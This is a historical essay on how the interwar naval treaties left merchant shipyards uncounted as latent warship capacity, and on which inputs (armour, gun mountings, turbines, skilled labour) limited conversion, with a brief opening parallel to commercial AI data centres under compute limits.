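# Merchant shipbuilding as hidden naval capacity between the wars, and the parallel with commercial AI data centres

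## What the naval treaties limited and what they left out

Between the two world wars, the leading naval powers tried to prevent an arms race at sea by treaty. Versailles (1919) disarmed the German navy. Washington (1922) set limits on the battle fleets of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy, and two treaties signed at London, in 1930 and 1936, extended the system and then loosened it. These agreements limited the number, size and guns of warships. They did not count commercial shipyards, their workers or merchant fleets, although a government could turn all of them to naval use in a war. Commercial data centres now pose a comparable problem because they hold the kinds of computer chip that train the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. A limit on AI training that ignored them would leave a good deal of computing capacity uncounted.

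### Versailles and the German yards

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German navy to six battleships of a pre-war type, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers, twelve torpedo boats and 15,000 men, and banned submarines. Germany could build a new armoured ship only to replace one that had been lost or was at least twenty years old, and the new ship could not exceed 10,000 tons.

Some clauses of the Treaty of Versailles restricted more than Germany's fleet. Article 191, in the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, banned submarines even for commercial purposes, and Article 194 barred the officers and men of the merchant marine from training in the navy. Article 168, in the U.S. State Department's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)*, confined the making of arms and war material to factories that the Allies had approved, which went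 further in controlling industry than any later naval treaty.

Yet the Allies set no limit on German merchant shipbuilding and treated it as a source of reparations. Under the terms in the U.S. State Department's *Annex III (1 to 9)*, Germany gave up every merchant ship of 1,600 gross tons or more and half the tonnage between 1,000 and 1,600. Its yards also had to build up to 200,000 gross tons a year for the Allies, who asked for only 124,260 tons in the first year, 12,000 in the second, and nothing after 1922. When German crews scuttled their interned fleet at Scapa Flow in 1919, the Allies demanded floating docks, cranes, tugs and dredgers equivalent to 400,000 tons in compensation. This was a one-time demand, and it did not ban German ports from replacing the equipment.

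German yards stayed busy with merchant ships even though Germany had almost no right to build warships. They launched 509,064 gross tons of merchant shipping in 1921 and 575,264 in 1922, according to figures that the President of the Board of Trade gave the House of Commons in Hansard (1925). The 1922 total was more than half the 1,031,081 tons launched that year by British and Irish yards, the world's largest shipbuilding industry.

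### Washington and London

*Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) stresses money among the victors' reasons for limiting their navies. It notes that the navy was the largest expense in both the Japanese and American budgets, and that neither Japan nor Britain could afford a naval race so soon after the war.

The treaty that the five powers signed at Washington on 6 February 1922 centred on capital ships, in practice battleships and battlecruisers. *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), published in Foreign Relations of the United States, defines a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with a gun above 8 inches in calibre. The tons are standard displacement, the weight of the ship with crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of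 capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. These totals limited replacement tonnage, so the fleets did not match them at first. Britain started with 580,450 tons and the United States with 500,650.

The powers also agreed to a naval holiday, under which they would lay down no new capital ships for ten years from 12 November 1921. Britain could still build two new ships, the United States could finish two it had already begun, and France and Italy could start replacements in 1927.

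The limits on warships smaller than capital ships were looser. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry a gun above 8 inches, but a navy could build as many as it could pay for. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to settle how these lighter ships would be distributed (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022, *The Washington Naval Treaty*). The London treaty of 22 April 1930 did so, but only Britain, the United States and Japan accepted totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The table combines the Washington figures with those in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

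| Power | Capital ships (1922) | Aircraft carriers (1922) | Cruisers (1930) | Destroyers (1930) | Submarines (1930) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 323,500 | 150,000 | 52,700 |
| Britain and the Commonwealth | 525,000 | 135,000 | 339,000 | 150,000 | 52,700 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 208,850 | 105,500 | 52,700 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | no total | no total | no total |
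| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | no total | no total | no total |

*Tons of standard displacement. The cruiser column adds together the treaty's separate figures for ships with heavier and lighter guns.*

The 1930 treaty also extended the ban on building new capital ships to the end of 1936, except for the French and Italian replacements. It exempted from its limits warships of up to 600 tons, and slow, lightly armed ships of up to 2,000 tons that carried no torpedoes.

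Japan had grown dissatisfied with its ratio. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits of 1922 and 1930 both lapsed on 31 December 1936. Britain, the United States and France signed the second London treaty in March 1936, after Japan had left the conference. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, caps the size and guns of each type of ship but not total tonnage. Instead, each signatory had to send the others the particulars of a new warship at least four months before laying its keel. From 1937 no treaty capped the overall size of the British, American or Japanese fleet. Germany had meanwhile escaped the Versailles clauses through an agreement with Britain in June 1935, which set its fleet at 35 per cent of the Commonwealth's tonnage. It renounced that agreement in April 1939.

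### What stayed uncounted

None of these treaties limited the number of private shipyards or of the berths where hulls were built. They also set no limits on engine works, boiler shops or the skilled men who worked there, or, outside Germany, on merchant ships and their crews. The duties to exchange information covered ships but not shipyards, so a signatory could double its berths without telling anyone. Under the Washington treaty, a power had to report the names of the capital ships and carriers it was replacing, the dates the new keels were laid and the new ships' dimensions. The 1936 treaty added horsepower, speed, fuel and the number of guns.

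The negotiators at Washington must have known that finished warships were not all that mattered, because several articles block short cuts to acquiring more. Article XIII forbade a power to turn a ship marked for scrapping back into a warship. Article XVII forbade a power at war to use as its own any warship that its yards were building for another country, whether or not that country had signed. Article XXII let a power at war suspend its other obligations but kept those two in force. The treaty therefore closed the quickest ways to get extra warships but let any signatory that went to war build new ones, which was slower.

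Only one article of the Washington treaty dealt with merchant ships. Article XIV prohibited peacetime preparations for arming them, except for "the necessary stiffening of decks" to carry guns of up to 6 inches. This exception was generous, since owners would rather stiffen a deck while the ship is being built than after it has entered service. The 1936 treaty repeated the clause almost word for word and raised the calibre to 6.1 inches. The value of such ships as a reserve of cruisers became part of the dispute over which the Geneva conference failed.

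Negotiators could limit shore facilities when they wanted to. In Article XIX, Britain, the United States and Japan promised not to enlarge their naval repair and maintenance facilities in certain Pacific possessions. The limits did not cover Hawaii or the three countries' home territories, so they did not apply to any of the main shipbuilding centres.

The League of Nations Covenant, rather than any naval treaty, came closest to counting industry. In Article 8, which appears in Coordinamento Adriatico's *Trattato di Versailles* (1919), members undertook to exchange "full and frank information" on their armaments and on industries "adaptable to war-like purposes". This undertaking set no limit on those industries, and the United States never joined the League. France later pressed the wider idea of counting industry under the name of war potential.

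### Latent capacity and breakout

Latent capacity is civilian plant, skills or equipment that falls outside a limit but could produce what the limit forbids. A berth for building liners is an example if it is long and strong enough for a cruiser. The mobilisation base is broader and covers all the yards, factories, workers and ships that a state can draw on when it expands its forces, including naval dockyards and other plant that already serves the military.

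Breakout means abandoning an arms limit, openly or secretly, by using existing capacity. The term comes from later debates over nuclear weapons, so applying it to the 1930s is an anachronism, though the practice existed then. The U.S. State Department notes that Germany had been building a navy in violation of Versailles for several years before the 1935 Anglo-German agreement permitted it. Japan, by contrast, followed the treaty's withdrawal procedure and gave full notice, but it then refused to discuss its construction. By 1938 the American, British and French naval authorities had concluded that it was building capital ships of more than 35,000 tons.

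Breakout time is the interval between the decision to exceed a limit and possession of a militarily or technically significant amount of what the limit forbids. A government can decide long before any outsider sees a keel laid, so its rivals may get much less warning than the breakout time. What counts as a significant amount is also a matter of judgement, because a few armed liners might matter a great deal on a trade route but hardly at all to a battle fleet.

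### Who had the yards and the ships

The returns of Lloyd's Register, the British society that surveys and classifies ships, show fairly well which countries held this capacity in the 1920s. They count merchant ships in gross tons, which measure enclosed space rather than weight, so the figures can't be converted into battleship tonnage. Comparisons between countries are safer. The Wellington Dominion's *Shipbuilding* (1926) reported that 2,193,000 tons were launched worldwide in 1925, just under half of them in the British Isles. The table lists that year's launches beside the Washington limits.

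| Country | Capital-ship limit, 1922 (Britain = 100) | Merchant launches, 1925 (gross tons) | Merchant launches (Britain = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Ireland | 100 | 1,085,000 | 100 |
| Germany | not a party | 406,000 | 37 |
| Italy | 33 | 142,000 | 13 |
| United States | 100 | 129,000 | 12 |
| Japan | 60 | 56,000 | 5 |

The newspaper printed no figure for France. On these numbers, Britain gained most from the treaties' omission of merchant shipbuilding. It had accepted equality with the United States in capital ships while launching eight times as much merchant tonnage. Japan, with three-fifths of Britain's battle fleet, launched about a twentieth as much merchant tonnage as Britain. Britain also led in other years. In 1927, Britain and Ireland launched 1,225,000 of 2,285,000 tons, or 54 per cent, against 13 per cent for Germany and 8 per cent for the United States, according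 to *World's Shipbuilding*, a press cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. At the end of 1929 they still had slightly more than half of the tonnage under construction, according to a trade journal in the Great Lakes Art Database.

Launches, however, record what shipowners ordered, which can be far less than the yards could build. In 1919, at the end of an emergency programme to replace wartime losses, the United States launched 4,085,000 gross tons of a world total of 7,144,000, according to Papers Past's *Merchant Shipbuilding*. Six years later it launched about 3 per cent as much. British yards launched 2,055,624 tons in 1920 and barely half as much in 1925. A March 1926 journal in the Great Lakes Art Database (1926) put the capacity of Britain's hundred or so yards at 20 per cent above the pre-war figure, when new orders were few. It was uncertain how much of this idle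 plant would still be usable ten years later, since yards without orders lose their men and the naval holiday took away the largest naval contracts. Merchant launches also leave out the state dockyards, which built warships directly, so they are a poor guide to the total capacity of Japan or any other country to build a fleet.

The world's merchant fleets totalled about 62,880,000 gross tons, according to a Lloyd's figure quoted in the same journal. Britain still had the largest fleet, and the United States had risen to second. Only the United States and, to a lesser degree, Brazil had made important gains in shipping during the war, according to a survey in FRASER, the historical archive of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Germany had handed over about 2.6 million gross tons in reparations by the end of 1922. Between 1920 and 1922 Lord Inchcape, acting for the British government, sold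 418 of the surrendered ships, totalling 1,850,000 tons, on the British market. After the settlement, Germany had working yards but few large ships, Britain had plenty of both, and the United States had a large new fleet and many empty berths.

How much naval strength was this capacity worth, and how soon could a government have had it?

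## What a merchant yard needed before it could build warships

What a yard needed depended mostly on the type of warship. In the 1930s a merchant yard could build a small escort vessel with most of the plant it already had. A cruiser or battleship also needed armour, guns and machinery that only a few firms could make, and a yard could not start making them just by hiring more shipwrights.

According to *Factories and Plant*, a volume of the British official history of the Second World War, some firms gave a large part of their resources to warships, others did no naval work in peacetime, and many built both warships and merchant ships. Harland and Wolff's yard at Belfast had berths long enough for a battleship, yet it kept eleven of its nineteen slips for merchant ships during the war. A purely merchant yard needed much more preparation than Belfast before it could build warships.

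Admiralty spending gives a rough idea of how much of a warship's cost lay outside the hull. In 1939 the Admiralty spent £19.2 million on hulls, £18.6 million on propelling and auxiliary machinery, and £23.8 million on armour, guns, mountings, ammunition, torpedoes and mines. Hulls took less than a third of this total. The last figure overstates the cost of arming new ships because it includes ammunition.

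### From the drawing office to the launch

A merchant yard's draughtsmen worked to the shipowner's requirements and the rules of a classification society such as Lloyd's Register, so they had no reason to learn how to protect a magazine, where a warship keeps its ammunition, or how to keep a ship afloat after a torpedo hit. This mattered less in Britain because the Admiralty's own corps of naval constructors designed the navy's ships and supplied overseers to private yards. Design still took time. According to Naval Gazing's *The King George V class*, work on Britain's new battleships began in 1933, and the Admiralty had to place orders by mid-1936 to lay keels on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty limits lapsed.

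Merchant yards bought steel plates and bars from ordinary mills and had the shears, punches, rolls and furnaces to cut and bend them. Warship builders used stronger steel in many places to save weight, but they shaped it with much the same tools. In wartime the harder problem was getting enough steel, since tanks, guns and vehicles were made with steel from the same mills.

A yard needed a slip long enough for the ship. British planners counted slips of 250 feet and over as suitable for ships of more than 2,000 tons, but battleships and fleet carriers needed 900 feet. Only six British firms had slips of that length: Cammell Laird, John Brown, Fairfield, Swan Hunter, Vickers, and Harland and Wolff. Shipyards could rarely enlarge a slip by much, so the Admiralty sometimes made the ship smaller. It cut a planned twin-screw corvette, a small escort, from 1,500 tons to 1,300 and accepted a limit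 of 1,900 tons for most destroyers.

Hull construction transferred most easily from merchant ships to warships. *Factories and Plant* treats it as basically the same for naval and merchant ships of similar size. Platers, riveters and shipwrights did the same jobs on both, using the same cranes. A warship had lighter plating and many more watertight compartments, which took more labour but little new plant. Between the wars, commercial orders also helped to pay for hull-building equipment, whereas only navies bought gun turrets. Even a yard without orders usually kept its berths, because the land had no other use.

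Merchant shipbuilders also knew how to launch ships of the size they normally built. Warships were launched as unfinished hulls, which freed the berth for another keel long before the launched ship was ready to fight.

### Engines, turbines and gears

Most merchant owners wanted slow, economical ships. A typical cargo steamer of the period needed around 2,500 horsepower, and a reciprocating engine, in which steam pushes pistons, supplied it cheaply. A fleet destroyer needed about 40,000 horsepower from machinery that would fit a narrow hull. Navies used steam turbines, in which steam spins rows of blades. A turbine runs best at 3,000 to 6,000 revolutions a minute and a propeller at 200 to 300, so large reduction gears have to connect the two. Slightly uneven teeth can make the gears noisy or cause them to fail, so makers cut the teeth very precisely in rooms with controlled temperature and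 humidity.

Almost half of Britain's fifty-two main shipbuilding firms had engine works, but only seven shipbuilders could make high-power turbines. The established turbine builders had spare capacity before the war. They easily met a rise in demand from 58 sets of turbine machinery in 1935 to 137 in 1939, while doing little more than half their work for the Admiralty. Once war broke out, they extended their shops, and the Admiralty turned to four makers of land turbines for some of its smaller vessels.

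Auxiliary machinery caused more trouble. Pumps, generators, and distilling and refrigerating plant for major warships fell behind schedule. The navy wanted only a few of each item, so makers had little reason to set up mass production, and the designs were too specialised to replace with commercial ones.

Conversion worked better where a civilian product was close to the naval one. Three firms and Chatham dockyard made Britain's submarine diesels before the war. The Admiralty then brought in seven makers of commercial diesels, gave them designs and supplied extra machine tools. Britain produced 46 submarine engines from 1935 to 1939 and 362 from 1940 to 1945.

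### Armour, guns and fire control

Some parts of a warship had no civilian counterpart at all, and very few firms made them.

| Component | Makers in Britain | Makers in the United States | Nearest civilian product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy armour plate | Three firms | Three firms: Bethlehem, Carnegie-Illinois and Midvale | None |
| Battleship guns | Two firms and the Royal Arsenal at Woolwich | Chiefly the Navy's own gun factory in Washington | None |
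| Heavy gun mountings | One firm, Vickers-Armstrongs | Chiefly the Navy's own gun factory | None |
| High-power turbines | Nine firms | Chiefly General Electric and Westinghouse | Turbines for fast liners and power stations |
| High-power reduction gears | Largely the turbine builders | Private firms, including General Electric and Westinghouse | Gears for fast liners |
| Fire-control gear | A few instrument makers, with new firms from 1935 | Chiefly Ford Instrument, Arma and General Electric | No close equivalent |

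*The British counts of firms come from Factories and Plant and describe the mid-1930s. The American column names the principal makers and is less exact.*

Armour plate is steel, like ordinary ship plate, but it is made very differently. Makers had to forge slabs that could be more than a foot thick, harden one face while keeping the back tough, and machine each piece to fit one place on one ship. No merchant yard owned the presses and furnaces for this. After most of the wartime capacity closed, the Admiralty had paid three firms to keep enough plant to make 18,000 tons of armour. By 1939 the building programme needed almost 60,000 tons, and the subsidised plant could not make even 18,000.

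Heavy guns needed very large forgings and long lathes. The Royal Gun Factory at Woolwich, Vickers-Armstrongs and Beardmore all had difficulty when they began making battleship guns again in the 1930s, and *Factories and Plant* describes the art as almost lost. They eventually made seventy-eight 14-inch guns for the new battleships, trials and coastal defence. NavWeaps credits Vickers-Armstrongs with 39, Woolwich with 24 and Beardmore with 15.

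A gun mounting is the machinery that carries, turns, elevates and loads the gun. On a battleship it filled an armoured turret, could weigh well over 1,000 tons and reached down through several decks to the magazines. In 1909 the First Lord of the Admiralty told the House of Commons that three British firms had the plant to make such mountings (Hansard, 1909). In the 1930s only Vickers-Armstrongs did, and the Admiralty had given it a monopoly so that it would keep the plant. A heavy mounting took three years to make, often much longer than the hull took.

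Fire control systems aimed a warship's guns. A heavy shell fired at long range could spend a minute in the air, during which both ships moved. Rangefinders and sights therefore fed a mechanical computer that predicted the target's position and sent aiming instructions to the turrets. Shipyards had neither the tools nor the people to make these precision instruments, but instrument and engineering firms could learn to. From 1935 the Admiralty brought in new firms that were short of other work. They often had the floor space already and mainly needed equipment.

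### Fitting out and trials

After the launch, tugs moved the ship to a quay called a fitting-out berth, where workers installed the remaining machinery, wiring, pipes and weapons. Merchant yards had quays and cranes for their normal trade, but most could not handle a destroyer or submarine. A warship also stayed at the quay far longer than a cargo ship, so even naval yards with enough building berths could run short of quay space. Vickers had foreseen this shortage at Barrow and planned to fit out three liners or aircraft carriers at once.

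Government investigators who inspected the yards in 1942 found that even the best naval yards needed more and larger cranes. About twenty yards, nearly all of them merchant yards, were building corvettes, minesweepers and other small warships. Most of these had inadequate fitting-out facilities, and much of their plant was more than fifty years old.

Sea trials came last. A merchant builder ran a new ship over a measured distance to test its speed and fuel consumption. Warship trials also had to test the guns, ammunition hoists and fire control, and only the navy had the crews and gunnery staff for this.

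British experience in the war matched these differences. Merchant yards built less than 5 per cent of the naval tonnage that British private shipyards produced between 1939 and 1945. With one exception, the battleships, carriers, cruisers, destroyers and submarines all came from the large naval yards or the state's Royal Dockyards. The merchant yards' share was low partly because the Admiralty reserved most of their slips for cargo ships and, in November 1939, told firms to go on building the types they knew. Merchant yards could therefore have built more warships if the government had been willing to do without the cargo ships, but that would not have supplied the missing turbines and turrets.

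### Welding and prefabrication

In the 1920s, skilled teams joined most hull plates by driving rivets through their overlapping edges. Arc welding melts the edges together instead. This saves the weight of the overlap, which mattered when a treaty limited a ship's tonnage. Welding also suits prefabrication, in which workers build large sections under cover and cranes lift them into place on the slip. Each section then takes up less time on the slip, and workers with brief training can do more of the job.

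Thomas Heinrich's *Warship Builders* (2020) compares the American, British, German and Japanese industries. According to Bailey's review, Heinrich found that American and German yards adopted welding and prefabrication more widely than British and Japanese yards before 1939, and that the Americans were far more successful with welding than the Germans. Bailey also points out that Britain built technologically equivalent warships more cheaply than the United States, a difference the book lacks the space to explain. Adopting welding early therefore did not guarantee cheap ships.

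British yards found it hard to change to welded sections, which needed a shop to make them in, somewhere to store them, heavier cranes and often more electrical power. Many old yards had no space to spare. In 1942 and 1943 an Admiralty committee approved almost £7 million of improvements to yards and engine works, nearly a third of it for welding.

Prefabrication could also bring in firms that had never built a ship. In July 1940 the Admiralty ordered its first thirty tank landing craft from shipbuilders. By the end of the year it realised it would need many more and turned to structural and bridge engineers, who made sections inland and sent them to the coast. Three derelict shipyards, at Middlesbrough, Stockton and Glasgow, reopened to assemble them. The engineers' first deliveries came only in the autumn of 1941, so even a simple, urgently needed vessel took most of a year. About seventy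 firms eventually made sections and twelve assembled the hulls. Groups of engineering firms built more than 1,100 of Britain's roughly 1,200 tank landing craft.

When the Admiralty applied the same method to corvettes and frigates from late 1942, hulls arrived faster than the yards could finish them. The Admiralty had to equip four derelict yards just for fitting out. Some yards also lacked the means to move the larger sections.

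These methods went furthest with American cargo ships. Time's *U.S. At War* describes a scheme in which the ships were so alike that a propeller from one state would fit a shaft from another and a hull from a third. Older yards with cramped sites adopted it more slowly than newcomers such as Henry Kaiser. According to *Anglo-American Naval Shipbuilding and Industrial Mobilization, 1937-1945*, a conference paper, the cargo-ship programme is a poor model for warships, which experienced British and American naval builders usually built in small series. Getway, in another review of *Warship Builders*, reports the same argument from Heinrich, that warships were too complex, and most classes too small, for the methods of Henry Ford's car plants.

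### Navy yards and private yards

As Bailey summarises Heinrich, the American and Japanese navies relied heavily on government yards, while the British and German navies had most of their warships built by private companies. Japan's state yards, such as Kure and Yokosuka, did not depend on merchant orders.

In Britain the Royal Dockyards mainly repaired the fleet. The Admiralty gave them some new ships to build so that it could check private builders' prices and keep its staff familiar with current designs. In 1932 they had about 70 per cent as much naval tonnage in hand or on order as the private yards. The new battleships of 1937 were too long and heavy for the dockyards' slips, so the Admiralty ordered all of them from private yards. The dockyards did not make armour either. During the war they completed only three cruisers and fourteen submarines.

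Private shipbuilding in the United States centred on three companies, Bethlehem Steel, New York Shipbuilding and Newport News, which Getway says cooperated as a cartel to survive the interwar years. *Industrial Mobilization of State-Owned Enterprise*, a paper on the US navy yards, argues that the Roosevelt administration expanded the government yards in response to this cartel, and that the expansion prepared them for wartime building. Several government yards built and repaired many types of ship, whereas private yards specialised more. When orders rose in 1939 and 1940, the Navy also paid directly for improvements at private yards.

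Heinrich concludes in *Fighting Ships that Require Knowledge and Experience* (2014) that many American combat ships came from experienced builders whose design and production skills had taken years to develop. If he is right, much of the wartime naval building capacity was already naval before the war, and a count of merchant berths would have overstated what a government could gain by converting them. His argument concerns complex warships and applies less to escorts and landing craft, which outsiders did learn to build.

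### The smallest input sets the rate

A yard's missing parts matter to a whole country's output as well. Suppose each ship needs a fixed amount *a* of some input, and the country can supply an amount *K* of that input in a year. That input alone would allow *K/a* ships a year. Every ship needs all its inputs, so annual output is the smallest of these figures:

*Ships per year = the minimum of K/a over all inputs*

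Economists call this a fixed-proportions or Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief. The input with the smallest *K/a* is the bottleneck component.

Suppose a hypothetical country has 20 suitable berths and each hull occupies one for half a year, so it can build 40 hulls a year. It makes 40 sets of reduction gears a year and each ship needs two, enough for 20 ships. It also makes 36 gun mountings a year and each ship needs three, enough for 12. It can therefore complete only 12 ships a year, and doubling the berths would add nothing. Doubling the output of mountings would raise the total to 20, the limit set by the supply of gears.

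The bottleneck changes with the type of ship. The figures in the next table are also invented, and each cell is annual capacity divided by the amount one ship needs. Berth capacity is lower for larger ships because fewer berths are long enough.

| Input | Escort | Cruiser | Battleship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berth-years on suitable berths | 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 | 30 ÷ 1 = 30 | 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4 |
| Reciprocating engines | 120 ÷ 1 = 120 | none needed | none needed |
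| High-power turbine and gear sets | none needed | 80 ÷ 4 = 20 | 80 ÷ 4 = 20 |
| Armour (tons) | none needed | 20,000 ÷ 1,000 = 20 | 20,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2 |
| Gun mountings of the right size | 300 ÷ 1 = 300 | 30 ÷ 3 = 10 | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 |
| Main fire-control sets | none needed | 24 ÷ 2 = 12 | 24 ÷ 4 = 6 |
| **Ships per year** | **120** | **10** | **1** |

Many merchant suppliers can make the engines an escort needs, so civilian industry contributes a great deal to building escorts. In the battleship column, adding merchant berths does not raise output, because the country can make heavy gun mountings for only one ship a year.

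When Britain rearmed, it had spare slips but was short of labour, heavy gun mountings and armour. In 1936 the government agreed to speed up the naval programme and build as much as industry could complete in three years, according to *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of the official history of war production. At the end of 1937 the ships under construction filled only about 65 per cent of slip capacity but employed nearly all the available labour. Before the armament firms expanded, they could make only half the heavy mountings the pre-war programme required and less than a third of the armour.

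Historians disagree about which shortage mattered most. Navy General Board, a naval history website, calls the time needed to make heavy guns the practical bottleneck on building extra battleships. *Planning and Profits*, a history of British naval armaments manufacture, identifies both large guns and armour plate. According to *Factories and Plant*, late guns would have caused serious delay if the mountings had not been at least as late. The disagreement arises partly because a shortage does no visible harm while a worse one is holding up the ship.

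Different ships can also compete for the same part. Britain's new battleships and its Dido-class cruisers both used 5.25-inch mountings, which were difficult to make, and the battleships had priority. According to NavWeaps, three of the cruisers entered service one turret short. Two others, Charybdis and Scylla, received 4.5-inch guns instead. The Admiralty got these cruisers by accepting a weaker armament, whereas the simple rule assumes that every ship of a type needs the same parts. Existing stocks can also ease a shortage. Four twin 15-inch mountings from older ships were available in the late 1930s, and the Admiralty designed the battleship Vanguard around them.

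The rule describes the rate of building once production is under way. The wait for the first ship depends on the part that takes longest to make, provided the navy orders everything at once. In the early 1920s the Admiralty had already ordered guns, mountings and armour for four battlecruisers before the Washington treaty stopped their construction, a minister told the Commons (Hansard, 1922). A government that ordered heavy mountings only after leaving the treaties had to wait about three years before it could arm a new battleship, however many merchant berths it had.

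## How the building holiday wore down yards and skilled labour

A yard that had built one battleship could not always build another ten years later. Unused capacity decays because, although berths last longer, machine tools go out of date, firms sell plant, and the skilled workforce shrinks if firms do not train enough men to replace those who retire or find other work.

A firm that loses 8 per cent of its skilled men each year and takes no apprentices has 66 per cent of them left after five years, 43 per cent after ten and 29 per cent after fifteen. The 8 per cent is an invented figure, but any steady loss compounds in the same way. To rebuild the workforce, a government has to wait for new apprentices to finish training, which usually took five years in British shipbuilding. Breakout time therefore lengthens while a limit is in force, even if every berth is still there.

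### The argument at Washington

The British navy raised this problem as soon as the Washington conference began. On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, proposed that Britain, the United States and Japan scrap 66 capital ships, built or planned, and start no new ones for ten years (The Spectator, 1921). *Decline of the Dreadnought* (Gamble, 1993) uses Cabinet and Admiralty papers to trace the British reaction. Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the Royal Navy, accepted the scrapping but opposed the complete stop. Britain had put off heavy ships during the war to build anti-submarine vessels, and he thought five years without such orders had almost broken the armament firms. If the gap lasted another ten years, he expected that the government would have to subsidise the firms and that "a hectic period of feverish building" would follow.

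Beatty's staff made the case in a paper the next day. They wrote that after a holiday governments would have to revive armour works and gun factories at great cost, and might then build up to six ships at a time for six or seven years. They preferred slow, continuous replacement, which would keep two docks always busy instead of using six docks for seven years in every twenty. Over twenty years, the two schedules would take up about the same dock time, 40 dock-years against 42. The Admiralty consulted the main manufacturers and settled on two ships every three years. That rate would have renewed a fleet of fifteen in about 22 years, close to the twenty-year life the treaty allowed a capital ship.

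The American timetable strengthened the British case. Under it, Britain would lay down fourteen ships between 1932 and 1934, but Beatty told his delegation that British yards could not build fourteen at once even in 1921. By late November Arthur Balfour, who led the delegation, was warning London that the three main powers would have to start 27 capital ships within two years of the holiday's end.

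Beatty's staff also presented steady building as a form of disarmament, since a country with two docks in use had less capacity to build warships than one with six. This is only partly convincing, because if a government never rebuilt the six docks, the holiday would have left it with less capacity than steady building. A small industry in regular work can also expand faster than one that has closed.

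The Prime Minister, David Lloyd George, told the delegation from London on 15 November that the holiday's chief virtue was that all capital shipbuilding would cease. He would rather pay subsidies to preserve the plant than weaken the effect on world peace by building battleships. Submarines and aircraft were also improving quickly, and he thought that within ten years it might be impossible to build a capital ship that could withstand them. If he was right, losing the means to build capital ships mattered much less than Beatty supposed.

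Balfour answered that later ministries might not keep up the subsidies, and that other countries might nationalise their plant and so keep a greater ability to build. At the end of November the Admiralty told the Cabinet that armour plant would need about £30 million of capital, and that subsidies for slips, armour and gun mountings would cost £5 to £6 million a year. Britain later paid roughly £7.5 million each for two battleships, so the Admiralty's programme of two every three years would have cost about £5 million a year. On these figures, subsidising idle plant would have cost about as much as building new ships. But if Britain had gone on building, the others would have too, and the treaty as a whole saved far more than either sum. Leopold Amery, First Lord of the Admiralty, estimated in 1923 that it saved £15 to £20 million a year, according to DesRosiers's *The Royal Navy, 1922-1930*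 (1966).

The Americans were less united than their public position suggested. Balfour reported that the Navy Secretary had seen "holes" in the holiday by the evening of Hughes's speech. American officials also conceded that other countries might struggle to maintain their armament plants. *Smaller Navies*, a report in New Zealand's Taranaki Daily News on 3 December 1921, gave another reason for their unease. Because the British ships were older, Britain would be due twelve replacements when the holiday ended, against four for the United States and one for Japan. Hughes nevertheless kept the holiday in his plan. On 10 December Lord Curzon, the British Foreign Secretary, instructed the delegation to accept it and suggested that admirals on both sides were working against their governments. Beatty denied this in writing, and Balfour stopped arguing against the holiday.

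### Two ships in fifteen years

Britain got an exception because the Japanese delegation refused to scrap the new battleship Mutsu and the Americans then insisted on completing two more of their own. An Admiralty spokesman told the Commons that Britain had to build two new ships if the agreed ratios were to hold (Hansard, 1922). The defence committee advising the Cabinet also expected the work to reduce unemployment on the Clyde and the Tyne, so the argument about yards had some influence.

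Balfour first asked for two ships of about 45,000 tons, built to the Admiralty's latest design. Hughes refused because ships of that size would upset the balance between the two fleets. According to Navy General Board, Balfour settled on 14 December for two ships of 35,000 tons and agreed to scrap four older battleships in exchange.

The two ships became Nelson, built by Armstrong Whitworth on the Tyne, and Rodney, built by Cammell Laird at Birkenhead, so neither hull went to the Clyde. Both were laid down in December 1922 and entered service in 1927. They gave armour and gun-mounting shops several years of work, which no other country's treaty allowance for new keels provided at the time. Britain then started no battleship until 1937, because the London treaty of 1930 extended the holiday. Between 1922 and the end of 1936 Britain laid two keels instead of the ten that the Admiralty's steady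 programme would have produced.

### The Ten Year Rule and the armament firms

British ministers had begun to cut naval orders before the conference met. In 1919 they told the armed services to plan their spending on the assumption that "no great war was to be anticipated within the next ten years", a policy historians call the Ten Year Rule. The navy temporarily suspended production, DesRosiers writes, and cut its fully commissioned battleships to twenty and then, in 1921, to sixteen. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, persuaded his colleagues to restart the ten years each day. The Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan had attacked Manchuria and Shanghai, but large orders for heavy ships did not come for several more years.

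The rule did allow for expansion in an emergency, and the Admiralty used that provision to protect its own people. When a committee under Sir Eric Geddes demanded a further £21 million of naval cuts in February 1922, the Admiralty refused to cut education and science drastically. It had set up a research department and enlarged its staff college. The navy therefore kept a core of trained officers, but skilled workers such as turret fitters in Newcastle had no such protection when their employers had no orders.

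The private armament firms shrank and merged. Of the three British companies that could make heavy gun mountings before the war, Coventry Ordnance Works closed in the mid-1920s, and Vickers and Armstrong Whitworth combined their armament and shipbuilding businesses in 1927 as Vickers-Armstrongs. Soon afterwards, Cammell Laird and Vickers pooled much of their steelmaking, including armour. The holiday was only part of the reason, as Armstrong Whitworth had lost a great deal of money on a paper mill in Newfoundland, and the Bank of England helped arrange its rescue. Mergers saved some specialised plant that two failing companies might have scrapped, but left the Admiralty dependent on a single maker of heavy gun mountings.

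### Buying yards to close them

In the late 1920s merchant yards still had more berths than their orders required. In 1930 the industry set up National Shipbuilders Security, under the Clyde shipbuilder Sir James Lithgow, to buy surplus yards and close them. Member firms funded it through a levy on the ships they sold. It usually demolished a yard's equipment and attached a condition to the site that barred shipbuilding there for decades, so the yard could not reopen when orders recovered.

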